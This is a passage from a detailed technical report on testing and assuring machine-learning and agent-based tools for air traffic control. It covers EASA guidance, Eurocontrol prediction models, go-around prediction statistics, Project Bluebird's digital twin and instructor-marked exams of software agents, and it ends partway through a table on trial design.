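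If developers adjust a model after seeing its test results and then test it again on the same flights, they gradually fit the model to those flights. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new one.

The safety assessment uses the test-set results, so developers should choose performance measures that suit it. An average error of 100 feet a minute, for example, is of little use if the danger comes from the few errors above 300 feet a minute. EASA also expects the tests to cover every pair of domain parameters, such as each aircraft type in each wind range, because a tool can perform well overall but badly in one combination.

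Developers also have to estimate the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate they saw in development and the one to expect in operation. Statistical learning theory gives an upper limit for it:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples, d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the probability that the limit does not hold. If d is 1 million and n is 100 million, for example, the limit is about 0.23, so a model that made no errors in training could still be wrong 23 per cent of the time. That limit is too high to show an error rate of one in 10,000. EASA accepts that these limits are often too loose for neural networks. Developers can instead calculate a limit from the test results alone, but this requires a large test set.

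The developers then test the model's stability. They retrain it with different random starting values, or with some records replaced, and check that the new version behaves much like the old one. They also make small changes to the inputs, for example by adding noise to the radar heights, and check that the predictions barely change.

Robustness tests are harsher and include corner cases, which are rare in at least two respects at once, such as an uncommon aircraft type on an exceptionally hot day. They also include inputs from outside the domain and inputs that developers have sought out because they make the model fail. Mathematical proof can sometimes establish that no small change to a given input will produce a bad output. But EASA notes that these methods are so far limited to local evaluations, so each proof covers only inputs close to the given one.

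Finally, the developers convert the model for the operational computer. They freeze its parameters, remove the parts used only in training, and translate the rest into another format, perhaps with lower-precision arithmetic. They then run the same test set through the original and converted models and check that the outputs agree within a tolerance they set beforehand. They also repeat the stability and robustness tests and measure how long each prediction takes, because even a correct prediction is useless if it arrives after the controller has issued the clearance.

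### Climb rates for the Network Manager

Eurocontrol is Europe's Network Manager, the body that balances traffic against capacity across the continent. Its neural network for climb and descent rates is one of the two air traffic examples that EASA works through. The network replaces one part of an existing program, so the team could begin by asking what would happen if that part failed. They listed the possible failures and traced each one to its effect on the service, such as a flight profile that is missing, wrong or late. They then worked back to the causes in a structured brainstorming session. The result was 18 safety support requirements, of which these are the most important:

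| Problem | What the team required |
|---|---|
| The prediction is late or missing | Time every prediction and raise an alarm above a threshold; handle up to 100 requests a second; test under heavy load |
| The prediction is wrong | Return an error code if the model can detect the fault; have the surrounding program check every prediction against set criteria |
| The model generalises badly | Apply learning assurance; evaluate the model on real flight plans before it enters operation |
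| The program cannot use the prediction | Calculate the rate another way, for example from Eurocontrol's standard aircraft-performance tables |

The fallback to the performance tables is the strongest part of this design. The old calculation has worked for years, so if the program rejects a prediction, the service gets less accurate but continues. However, the program can only reject predictions that look wrong. If the network predicts that BAW123 will climb at 1,000 feet a minute and it climbs at 700, the prediction will probably pass the check, because both rates are plausible.

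The analysis also relies on the weak assumption that the network cannot produce wrong rates for several different flights in a row. The team justified this by saying that testing would reveal any such design problem and the developers would fix it, but that assumes the tests will catch them all. If an airline changed how its crews climb after the team had collected its data, the network could produce wrong rates for that airline's whole fleet at once.

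The team used flights from January 2018 to September 2020 for training and testing. They calculated the actual climb rates from recorded positions, smoothed out the noise and removed about 0.1 per cent of 400 million samples as physically unrealistic. EASA gives the cut-off as 1,000 feet a minute, which is probably a misprint, since airliners often climb faster than that. The team also removed flights with several separate climbs and descents. This made the data cleaner, but it also made the test easier, because live traffic includes such flights.

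About 370 million samples remained. The team set aside a random 5 per cent for the test. That would be about 18.5 million samples, but EASA's text gives 25 million. EASA does not specify whether the draw kept all the samples from each flight together. If it didn't, the test results are probably too good.

The final network has ten inputs, including the airline, the aircraft type, the individual aircraft, the airports, the day of the year and the planned climb rate. The inputs do not include the aircraft's weight or the weather, although both affect how fast the aircraft climbs. The team had prepared wind data, but the final inputs include no wind measurement. Six hidden layers with roughly half a million adjustable parameters calculate the climb rate from these inputs.

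On the test flights, the network's predictions were much closer to the actual climb rates than those from the performance tables. The team also replayed three past days through a copy of the network-wide system, once with the old calculation and once with the new one. EASA reports the improvements without saying what unit they are in:

| Day replayed | Improvement in the average | Improvement in the maximum |
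|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.6% | 8.5% |

The February and August days fall within the period that supplied the training data, so the network had probably trained on many of the same flights. Only the December day came after that period, and it shows the smallest improvement. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, would explain this, but three days are too few to be sure, especially in a year when the pandemic disrupted traffic everywhere. The December figure is still the best guide to how the network would perform in service.

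When EASA published the example, the team had not yet investigated robustness, for instance how the network handles an airport or aircraft type that was not in its training data. The results therefore support the claim that the network predicts better than the old tables on ordinary flights, but they don't show how large its worst errors are or how often they occur, which a controller separating two aircraft needs to know.

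### Final-approach spacing

EASA's other air traffic example, a spacing aid for final approach, has a criterion that does address bad cases. A headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so if controllers keep them a fixed distance apart, the time between landings grows and the runway handles fewer of them. The aid keeps the time gap steady. To show that gap as a distance on the controller's display, it predicts how fast the following aircraft will fly. One learned model makes this prediction, and others add a buffer for the uncertainty.

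Eurocontrol's safety criterion compares the aid with existing practice. For each aircraft type, the developers take the time gaps that the existing distance minima produce in light wind. They then calculate the gaps that would result if every following aircraft were exactly on the aid's mark for the separation minimum. The criterion sets three limits, so that the aid cannot pass by lengthening most gaps while making a few much shorter. No more than half of the calculated gaps may be shorter than the old median, no more than 10 per cent may be shorter than the old 10th percentile, and no more than 1 per cent may be shorter than the old 1st percentile.

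Each group of flights, such as one aircraft type or airline, must meet this criterion before the tool uses its learned models for that group. The upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate must be below the target, give or take a small tolerance, so a low error rate in the records isn't enough on its own. If the records contain 50 landings by a rare type and none has too short a gap, the observed error rate is zero. The true rate could still be almost 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so the type stays on the cautious calculation. Bringing the upper end down to 1 per cent would take about 300 landings without an error.

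A few groups will still pass by luck. If a provider tests 100 aircraft types whose true error rates are all exactly at the limit, it should expect about five to pass. As further protection, the developers compare the learned results with a physics-based model and investigate the largest differences. The displayed minimum also can't fall below the radar separation minimum or the spacing that the leading aircraft needs to clear the runway.

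There is still no agreed way to certify models that predict a number. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes counting how often the error exceeds a set limit. This count is close to what Eurocontrol uses here, and it suits a safety assessment much better than the average error does.

### Go-arounds: missed and false predictions

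The SafeOPS project faced a different problem because go-arounds are rare. In *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (2022), Hernández, Beller and colleagues used public tracking data from April 2018 to February 2020 and found 773 go-arounds among 219,488 approaches at Munich and 1,318 among 370,855 at Frankfurt, or about 3.5 per thousand. They trained a separate model for each airport and made predictions at four distances from the runway.

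Two measures describe the results. Precision is the share of predicted go-arounds that happened, and recall is the share of actual go-arounds that the model predicted.

| Distance from runway | Munich precision | Munich recall | Frankfurt precision | Frankfurt recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 94% | 54% | 91% | 63% |
| 4 nautical miles | 91% | 21% | 90% | 43% |
| 6 nautical miles | 91% | 10% | 90% | 32% |
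| 8 nautical miles | 85% | 6% | 88% | 24% |

The model estimates the probability of a go-around for each approach, and the developers choose how high it must be before the tool alerts the controller. A higher threshold means fewer false predictions but more missed go-arounds. SafeOPS set a high threshold because controllers wanted this. It reports that in busy periods they would rather have definite information than a probability they aren't sure how to react to. At 90 per cent precision, they can treat a prediction as almost certain. CORDIS likewise reports that controllers accepted missed go-arounds provided the predictions were this reliable.

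The controllers the project consulted considered 4 miles the most useful distance, because it is the last point at which they can still change the plan. At that distance, the Munich model misses almost four in five go-arounds. Hernández and colleagues argue that this poses no safety risk, because controllers already handle go-arounds without predictions. Their argument holds as long as controllers keep expecting unannounced go-arounds.

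The percentages are also based on small numbers. The Munich figures are consistent with a test set with 192 go-arounds, in which the model gave 45 alerts at 4 miles and was right 41 times. At 8 miles they are consistent with 13 alerts, 11 of them right, so the true precision at that distance could be anywhere from about 55 to 98 per cent.

The results also depend on how the developers prepare the data. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) gives revised figures for Munich from an improved data pipeline, which found 646 go-arounds among 227,044 approaches. Recall at 4 miles stayed at 21 per cent, but recall at 2 miles fell from 54 to 34 per cent, so any safety case that used the earlier figure would have needed revising.

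The random split may have helped the original model as well. The most important input for Munich at 4 miles was the week of the year. In less than two years of data, most calendar weeks occur only twice, so the model could have learned that a particular stormy week had many go-arounds. The test set included other flights from that week. Testing on a later year would show whether the week helps predict go-arounds or only identifies past storms.

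The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SafeOPS* page calls the results promising, but research is still under way on whether the accuracy is high enough to improve safety.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The threshold matters so much because, when the events to be detected are rare, even a low false-alert rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. This applies equally to conflict alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are truly in conflict. If it detects 95 per cent of the true conflicts and gives a false alert for 1 per cent of the other pairs, it will produce about 100 false alerts and 9 or 10 correct ones.

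- True alerts: 95 per cent of 10, or 9.5
- False alerts: 1 per cent of 9,990, or about 100
- Share of alerts that are true: 9.5 out of 109.4, or about 9 per cent

Ten in every eleven alerts from this tool would be false, even though it classifies 99 per cent of pairs correctly. Even if the tool caught every conflict, only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be true. To make half the alerts true, the developers would have to cut the false-alert rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that never gave an alert would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

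Results at Zurich were very similar. Figuet et al. (2020), in *Predicting airplane go arounds*, predicted half of all go-arounds with a false-positive rate below 7 per cent, but Hernández and colleagues point out that only 2 per cent of the predicted go-arounds were real. The data covered almost 250,000 landings and only 715 go-arounds, so there were about 360 correct predictions and up to 17,500 false ones. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) had found the same problem, because an alert would have had to be on for much of the time to catch most go-arounds.

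Precision depends on how common conflicts are, so a figure from a test set with extra conflicts added will be far too high for live traffic. In the safety case, the developer should therefore report the false-alert rate and the expected number of real conflicts, from which a controller can work out how many false alerts to expect in a shift.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

The other calculation puts an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Suppose a tool goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n when p is small.

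A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If the developers retrain the model in response to a failure, they have a new model and must start counting again.

The three million trials have to be independent and of the right kind. Thirty radar samples from one climb are much closer to one trial than to thirty. Europe has 30,000 flights on a normal day, so at one trial per flight, it would take 100 days to collect three million. But if the developers want to know how often the tool misses a conflict, only conflicts count as trials. At a rate of 10 conflicts per 10,000 pairs of aircraft, they would need three billion pairs to obtain three million conflicts.

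Even then, the bound applies only to traffic like the test traffic, so a provider that requires a very low failure rate will usually need other safeguards besides the test record.

### What the record leaves out

When a tool suggests an action that the controller did not take, recorded traffic can't show what would have happened if the controller had followed the advice. This missing result is called the counterfactual, and more data can't supply it. Suppose the archive contains the crossing of BAW123 and AEU666, and the controller stopped BAW123 at flight level 340 until the tracks had crossed. Given the same situation, a resolution tool suggests turning AEU666 behind BAW123 instead. The archive can't show whether this was good advice, because nobody turned AEU666. The result would have depended on how quickly the pilot turned, whether a third aircraft was nearby and what the controller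 did next.

The developer could instead count how often the tool agrees with the controller, but this measures how closely it imitates controllers, not how safe it is. Turning AEU666 would count as an error, even though it may have been as safe as levelling off BAW123. The tool would also get credit for copying a controller's poor decision.

Comparing the recorded results of different actions is also misleading. Suppose controllers mostly level aircraft off when they see a conflict early, and turn them when they see it late. The aircraft they turn will end up closer together on average, so turning will look more dangerous even if it was the best choice available. Statisticians can correct for this if the data include everything that influenced the decision. But radar tracks and flight plans leave out much of it, such as what the controller had noticed and how busy they were.

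Even a tool that only detects conflicts has this problem to some extent. Controllers almost always resolve a predicted conflict before separation is lost, so a correct alert usually looks false in the recorded traffic. Developers can project the flights forward as if the controller had done nothing, but this requires a trajectory predictor. If they use the tool's own, its errors will affect both the alert and the projection used to check it.

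A go-around predictor can have the opposite problem. Beller and colleagues found this in 2022 when they worked through a scenario with five controllers, in which one aircraft was approaching a runway and another was about to take off from it. The researchers scripted the predictions, so they knew which were false. When the display predicted a go-around at 4 miles, the departing aircraft was already on the runway. The controllers kept it there, which blocked the runway, so they told the arriving aircraft to go around.

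When the prediction was correct, the aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically, whereas without a prediction they came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other with too little vertical separation. When the prediction was false, it led the controllers to order the predicted go-around for an aircraft that would otherwise have landed.

In live use, the archive would record that event as a correct prediction. The revised Munich figures are consistent with 31 alerts at 4 miles, four of them false. If controllers had responded to all 31 in this way, the archive would show every prediction as correct, and a developer who retrained the model on those records would be using four false alerts labelled as correct. At 6 miles, the controllers instead kept the departing aircraft off the runway and cleared the arrival to land, so a false prediction wasted a departure slot but remained visible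 as an error.

To find out what a suggestion would lead to, developers need a test in which the traffic can respond to it. The SafeOPS researchers had time for very few exercises with controllers, so they then simulated the new procedure. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating how often the procedure would lead to a loss of separation.

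## Simulation and marking by instructors

In a simulator, the traffic responds to the tool. If a resolution tool turns AEU666 behind BAW123, the simulator calculates where both aircraft go next, so the developer can see whether they stay apart and whether the turn creates a conflict with a third aircraft. The result is useful only if the simulated aircraft behave enough like real ones.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has published a detailed example. Its researchers build AI agents, programs that choose clearances and issue them to simulated aircraft. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes agents that could one day advise controllers, but in the tests the agents control the traffic alone.

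### A copy of London's airspace

The agents work in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that uses data from the original. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the 32 basic sectors of the London Area Control Centre, built from the records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A researcher chooses one or more sectors for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the simulator generates its movement instead, updating its position every six seconds.

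This gives the agent realistic traffic at the edges of its sector, but the recorded aircraft can't react to what it does. If the agent hands BAW123 on two minutes late, a real controller in the next sector might turn another aircraft to make room. In the replay, that aircraft flies exactly as recorded. The researchers can put people in charge of the neighbouring sectors instead, but then the simulation has to run at normal speed.

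To move the aircraft, the twin starts from BADA, Eurocontrol's standard model of aircraft performance. An aircraft climbs when its engines produce more thrust than it needs to overcome drag:

climb rate ≈ (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight

BADA adds corrections for temperature and for energy that goes into changing speed. It gives one answer for each aircraft type in given conditions, whereas real flights vary. The Bluebird team therefore uses past flights to learn how thrust, drag and speed differ from one flight to the next. For drag during a descent, the formula is:

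drag at height h = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve, each φ is a typical way flights deviate from it, and each α is the size of that deviation on a particular flight. The simulator draws new α values for each aircraft, so two Boeing 737s with the same clearance descend differently. Without this variation, an agent could do well by relying on a flight such as BAW123 to climb at exactly the same rate every time.

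### Whether the simulator can be trusted

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out an assurance case for the twin. Its top claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses, which are training and testing AI agents. Below that are four lines of argument with eleven main claims:

| Part of the twin | What the team compares it with | Main claims |
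|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | The data are relevant and complete; they are correct and usable |
| Virtual environment | The input data | It represents the data properly; it replays flights accurately; it generates realistic artificial traffic |
| Trajectory predictor | The replayed flights | It matches NATS's training simulator; its average predictions match real flights; its range of predictions matches real variation |
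| Link to the AI agents | Not specified | Messages arrive intact and on time; the team can measure the agents' performance; the agents can explain their plans |

Each line of argument depends on the ones above it, which helps the team find the source of an error. If a replayed flight matches the radar data but the predicted flight doesn't, the error is in the predictor.

Accuracy is how closely the twin's output matches the true data on a chosen measure, such as miles of position error. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace, which depends on whether it includes everything relevant in enough detail and avoids physically impossible behaviour. A simulator can have one without the other. For example, Bluebird's twin has no holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed or faster as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Even if it predicted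 every descent perfectly, it would poorly represent an afternoon when controllers had to put aircraft into holds.

The evidence so far is mixed. For descending Boeing 737-800s in one week of July 2019, the twin's average prediction of the descent rate was off by 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. Keane and colleagues report that the training data cover July to September 2019, which includes the test week, so the result may be too favourable. The remaining error is also large for a controller's purposes. In the crossing example, the climb rates that led to a loss of separation spanned only about 300 feet a minute.

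No simulator is likely to reproduce each individual flight that closely, so the range of simulated flights has to match the range of real ones. Pepper and colleagues compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to finish their descents. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.158, which means that at some point the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending differed from the real share by about 16 percentage points. The team has not set a limit for this gap. It is also a poor guide to the slowest and fastest few flights, which are the ones most likely to cause a tool to make mistakes.

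Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. They say the case sets out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. It covers accuracy and fidelity, but not yet safety. For operational use, they would expect stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin fails, and measures of extreme errors rather than average ones.

### Thousands of exercises a day

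A fast-time simulation runs faster than real time. Bluebird's twin can simulate the whole London area at about 10 times normal speed, a single sector at 50 times, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. At 50 times normal speed, one copy of the twin could run 2,400 half-hour exercises in a day, if the agent can decide that quickly. If none of them had a loss of separation, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about one in 800 exercises, with 95 per cent confidence.

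That figure would apply only to simulated traffic. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If the twin never produces a climb slow enough to expose a flaw in the tool, ten million runs won't reveal it.

Developers can design simulated traffic to include more difficult situations. Bluebird's scenario generator lets them set the traffic density, the angle at which aircraft meet and the weather. The team has also used GPT-5, a large language model, to turn written requests into traffic. After feedback on its mistakes, GPT-5 met every benchmark for scenarios meant to have no conflicts. It is harder for software to check whether traffic matches a request for two aircraft flying one behind the other and a third crossing their path, so Keane and colleagues propose that controllers judge those results.

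The twin automatically counts losses of separation, early exits from the sector and aircraft that leave at the wrong level, and it estimates fuel use. The researchers consider these measures insufficient because good controlling means balancing safety, efficiency and order in ways that depend on the situation. So they asked the people who mark trainee controllers to mark the agents too.

### Machine Basic Training

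New trainees at NATS's college take a five-month course called Area Basic. They handle about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector, Medway, and then sit unseen exam exercises. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course for software agents over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, and called the result Machine Basic Training. Agents can run the practice exercises any number of times, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

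The college marks six competencies, and the machine version keeps four of them. Safety covers keeping aircraft apart by a method that doesn't depend on later instructions. Controlling covers giving effective instructions, such as accurate headings and timely climbs. Planning means anticipating how the traffic will develop. Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

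The researchers left communication and human factors out of the exam. An agent sends its clearances as text, so no pilot mishears them, and it can issue several at once, whereas a controller has to wait for a free moment on the radio. The agreements with neighbouring sectors are also fixed in advance. The exam is therefore easier than the college's in these respects.

Each agent takes three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches and marks each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", with written reasons. A separate certified assessor then reads all the reports and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with no fixed pass mark. An agent will probably not fail for a small isolated error, but may fail for a repeated one. It must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

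Marks like these are useful only if instructors broadly agree. To check this, the researchers replayed 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. They measured agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructors, n is the number of runs, and S measures how far apart the runs' ranks are when added up across instructors. W is 1 if all the instructors rank the runs in the same order, and averages about 0.14 if seven instructors mark at random. W was 0.64, and instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. This is good evidence that they were recognising real differences in quality, but one instructor could still mark a run noticeably higher or lower than another would.

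The exam exercises also had to be the same in the twin as at the college. A position error of a few miles could remove a conflict that the exercise's designers had put there on purpose. The researchers took clearances that trainees had issued at the college, fed them into the twin at the same moments, and compared the resulting tracks:

| Exam exercise | College runs compared | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
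|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The limits were 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the horizontal and vertical separation minimums. They are fairly loose, because two aircraft each off by 2.5 miles in opposite directions can be 5 miles closer together than they should be. But the average errors are far smaller, and the researchers checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits had not added or removed a conflict.

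This comparison shows that the twin reproduces the college's simulator, but not that it reproduces real traffic. Aircraft in the simulator respond to a given set of clearances without the random variation of real flights. The exam therefore doesn't show what would have happened if BAW123 had climbed unusually slowly. The instructor has to consider that possibility and mark the agent accordingly.

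### How Hawk and Falcon did

Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, and adjusts them with an optimisation algorithm until it finds an efficient plan that meets its safety and exit requirements. Hawk's developers then revised the agent, and it took the exam again in August.

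| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed constraint. Its solutions looked less like the techniques the college teaches, which lowered its mark for controlling. Richard Cannon of NATS explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that limited processing power in the first round meant the team had to restrict how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with a live exam. That agent then struggled with long-term planning.

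Hawk's improvement shows the value of written reports. In January, three aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to affect two other sectors. The assessor also found that Hawk dealt with conflicts through short-term plans. A count of losses of separation would not have revealed these problems, because no aircraft lost separation. Hawk's developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level.

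Both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, which raises a doubt about the August result. If so, the developers revised Hawk after reading detailed comments on the same exam. They may have made it a better controller in general, or partly fitted it to those exercises. EASA's warning about reusing a test set applies here too, and testing Hawk on new exercises would settle the question.

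### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Hawk failed on safety even though no two aircraft got too close to each other. The assessor's summary lists six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk then issued headings to correct. Falcon received a similar comment.

An agent keeps separation if the aircraft stay far enough apart. It ensures separation if it issues clearances that will keep them apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the radio fails. If an agent clears BAW123 straight to flight level 380 and the aircraft happens to climb fast enough, the agent has kept separation without ensuring it. It could have ensured separation by first stopping BAW123's climb at flight level 340.

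A short test can miss this mistake, whereas an instructor can recognise it the first time the agent makes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that BAW123's climb rate is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 feet a minute and a standard deviation of 200. It will fall in the dangerous range, between about 460 and 760 feet a minute, on about 11 per cent of flights. If an agent issues the direct climb once in each of three exercises, the chance of seeing no loss of separation is about 70 per cent. If the simulator gives BAW123 the same 1,000 feet a minute every time, no loss of separation will occur however many exercises are run.

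The tool can check the climb every six seconds and propose a turn as soon as BAW123 falls behind, but the controller then has to notice the new suggestion, find a gap on the radio and wait for the pilot to respond. The case for a narrower margin is therefore weaker for an advisory tool than for an agent that acts alone. However, levelling aircraft off for every distant crossing would waste fuel and give the controller more instructions to issue, so instructors have to judge how much uncertainty a clearance should allow for.

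Bluebird's researchers are trying to turn part of that judgement into a calculation. The twin has a measure called technical safety that projects the traffic forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks that aircraft will stay apart without further instructions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a new rule-based agent, Mallard, with a similar check built in. Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow parallel lanes 7 nautical miles apart. If each stays within a mile of its lane, aircraft in neighbouring lanes remain at least 5 miles apart.

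Mallard first makes an efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute radio failure. If it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions, such as a change of lane or level, in order of preference. It simulates the whole sector again after each one to check that the solution doesn't create a new conflict elsewhere. If up to three successive changes don't produce a safe plan, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which its developers count as a failure.

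Mallard has so far handled only a few Machine Basic Training scenarios, and its full evaluation is still to come. Relying on the twin alone would weaken that evaluation, because Mallard uses the same twin to choose its clearances. If some aircraft climb more slowly than the twin predicts, Mallard will choose clearances that are too tight and the test will pass them. Keane and colleagues raise the related question of whether the twin can be assured separately from the agents that use it. Tests on a second, independently built simulator and on real traffic would help.

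### Agents that learn

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard are not machine-learning tools, although the digital twin they run in has machine-learned components. Bluebird has also trained agents by reinforcement learning, but it has not published exam grades for them. The teaching case *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical scenario in which such an agent has passed Machine Basic Training and entered a live trial.

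The published tests of Bluebird's learned agents are much simpler. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents in an artificial sector with one or two aircraft. In the collision-avoidance task, both aircraft flew at the same level and the agent could only turn them. The researchers penalised frequent instructions and added a program that combines several small turns into one, because a controller says "turn left 30 degrees" once rather than "turn left 10 degrees" three times. This makes the output more usable, but the task is still much simpler than controlling a busy sector.

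They reviewed earlier studies and found similar simplifications. In one, the agent could change only the aircraft's speeds. A more realistic study let the agent change headings, levels and speeds for several aircraft, but penalised it only for losses of separation. An agent trained that way receives no penalty for a direct climb that happens to keep the aircraft separated, although the college would fail it for not ensuring separation.

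Research on small drones has tested learned separation on a larger scale, though without controllers. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) reports 300 evaluation runs after 2,500 training runs of about 12 minutes each. A few collisions still occurred. The researchers suspect that in dense traffic, one drone's manoeuvre confused or delayed the others, an effect that tests with two aircraft would not show.

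*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) reports 100 simulations at each of 21 levels of corruption in drones' satellite position data, from none to the maximum. A developer could test an advisory tool the same way, using late radar updates or clearances that the controller has not yet entered, to find out how bad the data can get before the suggestions become unsafe. But 100 runs per level are enough to reveal only fairly common failures. Even if none occurred at a given level, the true failure rate could be about 3 per cent.

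### From an exam to an advisory tool

Carvell and colleagues call their method human-in-the-loop testing because people watch and mark the agents, but nobody in the exam receives a suggestion and decides whether to accept it. The marks are therefore evidence about the quality of the agent's decisions, but not about whether a controller would catch a bad decision or lose skill by relying on good ones. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers who watched the two agents at work often judged them to fall short of good controlling, but these controllers were not using the agents' advice either.

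A pass would also mean less for software than for a person. A trainee who passes goes on to more advanced training and is still far from controlling live traffic alone. The college can also assume that someone who handles three exercises well has understood the principles and will apply them in a fourth. That assumption is much less safe for software, especially software that has learned from examples and whose reasoning nobody can trace. Keane and colleagues plan to gather broader evidence from all 12 versions of the college exam, and then from real sectors on different dates and at different times of day. Bluebird also planned to feed an agent live traffic data in 2026, according to Aerospace America.

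The exam also does not measure the rate of unsafe suggestions, which a safety assessment needs. The resolution tool described earlier was required to make no more than one unsafe suggestion in 10,000. Three exercises can show that an agent makes a certain kind of mistake, but they are far too few to show that the mistake is that rare. Fast-time simulation can provide enough runs if its developers have a reliable automatic test for unsafe clearances. Instructors could help validate that test by marking a sample of the same runs.

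An agent that controls traffic well might still give poor advice. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two likely roles for agents: controlling the sector under supervision, and making recommendations that a controller can reject. The exam is closer to the first role, because the agent carries out its own plan from start to finish. As an adviser, Falcon, which plans for several aircraft together, might propose a turn for AEU666 and a climb for BAW123. If the controller accepts only the climb, the result may be a conflict that was in neither the agent's plan nor the controller's. Developers can test part of this without a controller by having the simulator reject or delay some suggestions at random and checking whether the remaining ones are still safe.

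## Trials with working controllers

In a human-in-the-loop trial, controllers handle simulated traffic in real time, with and without the tool. It is usually the first test in which someone has to decide what to do with the tool's advice. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) argues that safety depends on how an AI system interacts with people, procedures and other equipment, and so is not a property of the system alone.

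### How to build a trial

Suppose a provider wants to test the resolution tool in the sector where BAW123 and AEU666 cross. The trial team recruits controllers who are licensed for that sector or one much like it, because a controller who is still learning the sector will do badly for reasons unrelated to the tool. The simulator shows them the displays they use at work. Pseudo-pilots in another room play the crews of the simulated aircraft. They read back each clearance over the radio and type it into the simulator, and they can answer late or refuse a heading because of a storm. Software can replace them more cheaply, but the radio exchanges are then usually tidier than in real life.

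Each controller works both with and without the tool, so that evaluators can tell whether a good result came from the tool, the controller or the traffic. In an older FAA trial, 16 certified controllers handled two levels of traffic using paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or software that detected conflicts and let them try out a clearance before issuing it.

The traffic has to be equally difficult with and without the tool, but a controller who sees the same traffic twice may remember where the conflict was. Trial teams therefore write matched scenarios, which contain the same conflicts but look different. MAHALO, a European project on conflict resolution, used a roughly octagonal sector that could be rotated to make the traffic look new.

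Controllers also get better as they become used to the simulator, and worse as they tire. If they all used the tool last, the team could not separate its effect from practice or fatigue. The usual remedy is to vary the order. With 12 controllers and four conditions, it might look like this:

| Controllers | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No tool | Tool works | Tool stops midway | Tool gives some wrong advice |
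| 4 to 6 | Tool works | Tool gives some wrong advice | No tool | Tool stops midway |
| 7 to 9 | Tool gives some wrong advice | Tool stops midway | Tool works | No tool |
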